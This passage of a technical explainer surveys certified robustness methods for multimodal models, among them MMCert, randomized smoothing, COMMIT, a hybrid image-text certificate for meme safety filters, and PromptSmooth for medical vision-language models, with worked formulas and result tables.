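For example, a kitchen clip might have 10 images and 20 pieces of audio, with each sample containing one image and two pieces of audio. If $p_A = 0.80$ for "wash" and $p_B = 0.15$ for "cut", then "wash" leads by 0.65.

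| Images altered | Audio pieces altered | Samples unaffected ($\rho$) | Lead needed | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81% | 0.38 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 72% | 0.56 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 64% | 0.71 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 63% | 0.74 | No |

"No" means only that the proof fails. There may still be no attack that works.

### Emotions and road scenes

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, using clips of actors expressing seven emotions and a model with attention-based fusion. They classified each clip by a vote over the model's predictions on 100 subsets of the clip, each containing 5 of the 108 video frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio samples. With its original training, the model had low accuracy on such small subsets, so they retrained it on inputs with at most 5% of the elements left.

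The MMCert paper compares its method with randomized ablation, a certificate for single images, extended here by pooling the elements of both modalities. When the attacker could alter eight elements in each modality, MMCert guaranteed a correct label for more than 40% of the test clips, and randomized ablation for none. To reach similar accuracy without an attack, randomized ablation drew 3,000 elements from the pool for each sample, which gave about four video frames but three times as much sound as MMCert uses. Under the certification formula, with 100 votes, even a unanimous result can be certified only if at least about 57% of samples avoid all 16 altered elements. That share is about 61% for MMCert and 54% for randomized ablation.

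Replacing elements is harder to guard against than adding or deleting them. With ten changes per modality, certified accuracy was zero for replacements, above 40% for additions and above 60% for deletions. A replacement removes true evidence, as a deletion does, and also inserts false evidence, as an addition does, so certifying a prediction against it requires about twice the lead.

The second test was road segmentation on KITTI, where the model marks each pixel of a street scene as road or not, using a colour image and a depth image. MMCert again beat randomized ablation for every combination of budgets. Wang and colleagues also varied how they divided 10,000 sampled pixels between the two images. The division made little difference when the attacker could alter the same number of pixels in each. When the attacker could alter more depth pixels than colour pixels, sampling fewer depth pixels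 gave better certified results.

This follows from the formula, since $\rho$ is close to $\exp(-\sum_i r_ik_i/n_i)$ when the samples and budgets are small. If the attacker can alter four times as many depth pixels as colour pixels, sampling 9,000 colour and 1,000 depth pixels instead of 5,000 of each lets the same votes guarantee the prediction against an attack almost twice as large. But sparser samples contain less evidence, so the votes may agree less. Wang and colleagues recommend the change only if accuracy without an attack holds up.

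### How one modality uses up the guarantee

The modalities draw on the same lead, so a larger budget for one leaves less for the other. The next table applies the theorem to the emotion test, assuming that all 100 votes agree:

| Video frames altered | Most sound samples that can also be altered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 4 | 27 |
| 6 | 19 |
| 8 | 11 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 11 | No certificate |

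In the certificate, each altered video frame counts as much as about four altered sound samples. This ratio depends only on the fraction of each modality that is sampled, not on how sensitive the encoders are. A fragile or dominant modality affects the certificate only through the votes.

The proof also assumes that every affected sample votes for the wrong label, even if a clean modality, such as sound, would have kept many of those votes correct. If the model never sampled the weak modality, the guarantee would hold against attacks of any size on it, but the model would lose all the information in that modality.

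The guarantees cover only small changes. The clips have 22,050 sound samples per second, so 42 of them last about two milliseconds. Using 1,000 unanimous votes instead of 100 raises the maximum number of altered video frames covered from 10 to 13. No number of votes could raise it to 14, because more than half of the samples used for voting would then be affected. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of votes. In the road test, the guarantee can cover at most 35 altered colour pixels out of 465,750, even with clean depth data and unlimited votes.

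MMCert provides no protection against an attack that slightly changes every element, as PGD usually does to an image, because every sample then contains altered elements and $\rho$ is zero.

Sampling works poorly when the label depends on a few details in both modalities. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* applied this kind of sampling to 100 memes that a safety filter called unsafe, though each meme's picture and words were harmless alone. With half of each modality left, an average of only 12% of the random samples got the label "unsafe", and no meme received a certificate. The test evidently used a much stricter threshold than the paper sets for its own method, so the comparison is uneven. But a lower threshold would not have helped the average meme, because altering a single element affects half of the samples at this sampling rate,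 far more than the 12% that got the right label.

### Adding noise instead of removing elements

Randomized smoothing covers small changes to every pixel. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input and again takes the most common label. That label cannot change as long as the total size of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes) is below

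$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is about 0.64.

In *COMMIT*, a certificate for car detectors with a camera and a laser sensor, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) allow different noise for each sensor. If the camera input changes by $M_x$ and the laser input by $M_p$, the combined change counts as

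$$\sqrt{M_x^2/\sigma_x^2 + M_p^2/\sigma_p^2}.$$

If the detector can withstand a total change of 1 and the camera change uses 0.6, then 0.8 remains for the laser, because the changes add as squares (0.6² + 0.8² = 1²). More noise on a sensor makes a given change count for less, but it also makes the sensor's data harder to use.

The attacker in their experiments rotates the car ahead or changes its distance, which alters both sensors' data consistently. They ran the detectors at closely spaced positions and used the noise guarantee to cover the positions in between. This relies on an assumption about how the data change between positions, which they checked empirically. The table gives certified results for the widest ranges, in 62 simulated scenes for each type of change. "Found" means that the detector's confidence stays above 0.8, and "located" means that its box overlaps the true one by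 more than half.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation up to 30°, found / located | Distance 10 to 15 m, found / located |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% / 0% | 27.4% / 0% |
| SECOND | Laser | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% / 53.2% | 61.3% / 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only CLOCs, a fused detector, had any guarantee of locating the car over these ranges. On guarantees for detecting it, each fused detector did better than the camera-only detector in one test and worse in the other. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv relies heavily on image features, which would make it vulnerable when the car's distance changes.

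### A joint certificate for words and pixels

The hybrid method in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations* adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces random text tokens, because Gaussian noise cannot be applied directly to words. It then computes the worst case for both inputs together, given limits on the number of changed tokens and the size of the image perturbation.

The paper first tested the method on census records, which contain both numbers and categories. With no categories altered, more than 30% of the records had a correct, certified label when the numbers could change by up to 1.9. With two categories altered, no label could be certified for changes to the numbers larger than 0.75.

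The main test used memes that are unsafe only as a combination of image and text. The attacker could perturb the image and add tokens to the end of the text. With three added tokens and an image perturbation of size 0.5, certified accuracy was 38%. With five or more added tokens, almost no memes had a certificate, even for tiny image changes. On memes where at least one method gave a certificate, the average image radius was 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covered only the image. The text guarantee was much weaker when the attacker could change tokens anywhere. It covered 0.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.02 for a text-only certificate, because changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe meme safe.

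These results depend on a very low threshold. The filter labels a meme unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies get that label, whereas an ordinary majority vote would require more than 50%. This makes an "unsafe" label easier to certify, but it probably causes more false alarms, which the certificate does not limit.

Like other defences, smoothing can lower clean accuracy. With moderate noise on the image and a quarter of the eligible tokens replaced, accuracy was 94.0% when only added tokens could be replaced and 33.8% when any token in the text could be. Computing the full set of joint guarantees for one meme with 10,000 samples took about 500 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

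### Certificates for medical vision-language models

Medical models similar to CLIP pick the phrase that best matches a scan, but they often fail on noisy images, so randomized smoothing can certify few of their predictions. In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues keep the model frozen and learn a few vectors that replace the ordinary words in front of each label. The few-shot version learns these vectors from 16 noisy training images per class. The zero-shot version adjusts them for each test image so that the model predicts confidently and consistently on noisy copies of that image.

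The table gives certified accuracy on images of nine types of colon tissue. Diffusion smoothing, the main competitor, uses an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

| Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 49.4% | 20.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Diffusion smoothing | 57.0% | 41.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| Few-shot | 78.2% | 52.2% | 26.4% | 17.6% |
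| Few-shot and zero-shot combined | 81.8% | 74.8% | 48.4% | 45.6% |

The combined results need caution because the smoothing theorem assumes that the classifier stays the same when the attacker changes the image, but the zero-shot step adjusts the classifier to that image. An attacked image could therefore lead to different prompts and a different classifier. The few-shot prompts stay fixed, so the theorem applies to them directly, but their advantage over diffusion smoothing almost disappears at the larger radii.

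The radii are also small compared with the perturbations used in most experiments. These images have 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so a radius of 1.5 allows every value to change by about one brightness level (1/255). Covering every perturbation that changes each value by up to 8/255 would take a radius of about 12.

*Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025) introduces PromptSmooth++, a successor to PromptSmooth that also adapts the image side. Its few-shot version learns visual and text prompts together. Its zero-shot version adds small trainable matrices to the image encoder and adjusts them at test time, which raises the same question about the theorem. Shamshad and colleagues report significantly higher certified accuracy than earlier methods across several models and kinds of medical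 image, with high clean accuracy. "Multimodal" refers to the parts of the model that PromptSmooth++ adapts; the guarantee still comes from Gaussian smoothing and sets no separate budget for altered text, such as a patient's notes.

Jain and colleagues conclude that certifying a whole multimodal language model, including its fusion and its generated answers, remains difficult. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* extends smoothing to generated answers by first sorting them into classes, such as harmful and harmless. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) limits how much an attack can change the direction of an encoder's features. Guaranteeing the final label would also require proving that the fusion step and everything after it give the same label for all features within that limit.
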